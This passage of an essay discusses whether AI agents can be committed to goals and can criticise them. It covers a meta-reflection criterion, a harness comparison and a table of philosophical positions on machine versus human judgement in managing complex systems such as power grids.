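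Fleig-Goldstein argues that meta-reflection towards a goal is both necessary and sufficient for being committed to it, and that such commitments make an agent responsible. A commitment can be weak, like that of a vegan who eats meat when she is very hungry, or strong, like that of one who would rather starve. He counts the second vegan as more committed if everything that would make her give in would also make the first give in, but not the other way round. An examiner can judge how committed an agent is from its behaviour, without reading beliefs and desires from a brain or a network's weights.

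ARC Prize came close to such an experiment when it tested Astra with two harnesses. At the same reasoning setting, Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its hidden reasoning and 54.8% when it could keep only its notes. The limit lowered Astra's score, but Astra didn't necessarily lack meta-reflection, because perhaps no system could have done better with notes alone. Applying the criterion requires knowing the best possible strategy under each limit, and nobody knows that for a national grid.

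Being committed to a goal is also different from questioning it. Many chess programs search less deeply when they are short of time, which looks like a little meta-reflection aimed at winning, but they can't evaluate whether winning is worthwhile. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a system can be committed to any goal, including winning at chess, so passing his test wouldn't show that a machine can recognise a bad goal.

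He counts the text that a language model works from as one of its limits, so an examiner could adapt the test to do this by adding a misleading target to that text. Suppose an agent's job is to protect customers, and the examiner tells it to do so by minimising the average outage. If the agent drops the target when it starts to endanger people but otherwise keeps it, the agent is treating the target as a method it can criticise. The examiner could give a human operator the same target and compare the two. The test would still depend on the examiner's idea of what protecting customers means, so it couldn't show whether the agent or the operator would find fault with that idea.

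### What each position predicts

| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas: no machine is equal to a mind | For any consistent machine, people can see a truth of arithmetic that it can't prove | Evidence that people can't tell whether the machine is consistent, but no result in a control room |
| Landgrebe and Smith: machines can't master complex systems | Machines fail when tests keep changing and training can't cover them | Machines repeatedly match people on such tests, unless one rejects every test they pass |
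| Deutsch: training for a testable objective won't produce a thinker | Trained systems don't invent sound criticisms of their own goals | A trained system often does so, including for goals that nobody had criticised before |
| Wood and Rebera: nobody can put practical judgement into a machine | Machines miss important things that nobody told them to look for | Machines notice them as often as good operators do, with no more false alarms |
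| Danielsson and Uthemann: AI is unsuited to managing rare crises | Machines do worse than officials when the goals emerge during the crisis | Machines do as well in realistic simulated crises that are new to both |
| The human lead is empirical | Better machines reduce the lead | The lead stays the same on fair tests through many generations of very different machines |
| Machines already match people | Machines find as many hidden faults in assumptions and goals, with as few false alarms | People do clearly better on the same material |
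| People should decide because they have to live with the result | Nothing about who notices more errors | Moral or political arguments, but no test result |

No result could refute Lucas's position, because he would say that a machine that could do everything a mind does had become a mind. The same is true of Landgrebe and Smith's position if they treat every success as a sign that the test was compromised. But a position that fits every result is nearly useless to a company choosing between an operator and an agent, because it doesn't help the company predict which will miss more faults next winter.

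Test results also can't refute the claim that people should decide because they have to live with the result. This doesn't weaken the claim, because it is about who should decide, not who notices more errors.

The claim that machines will eventually match people is also impossible to refute if it has no date, because its supporters can answer every failure by telling us to wait. Giving a date would make it testable, as Metaculus did when it projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.
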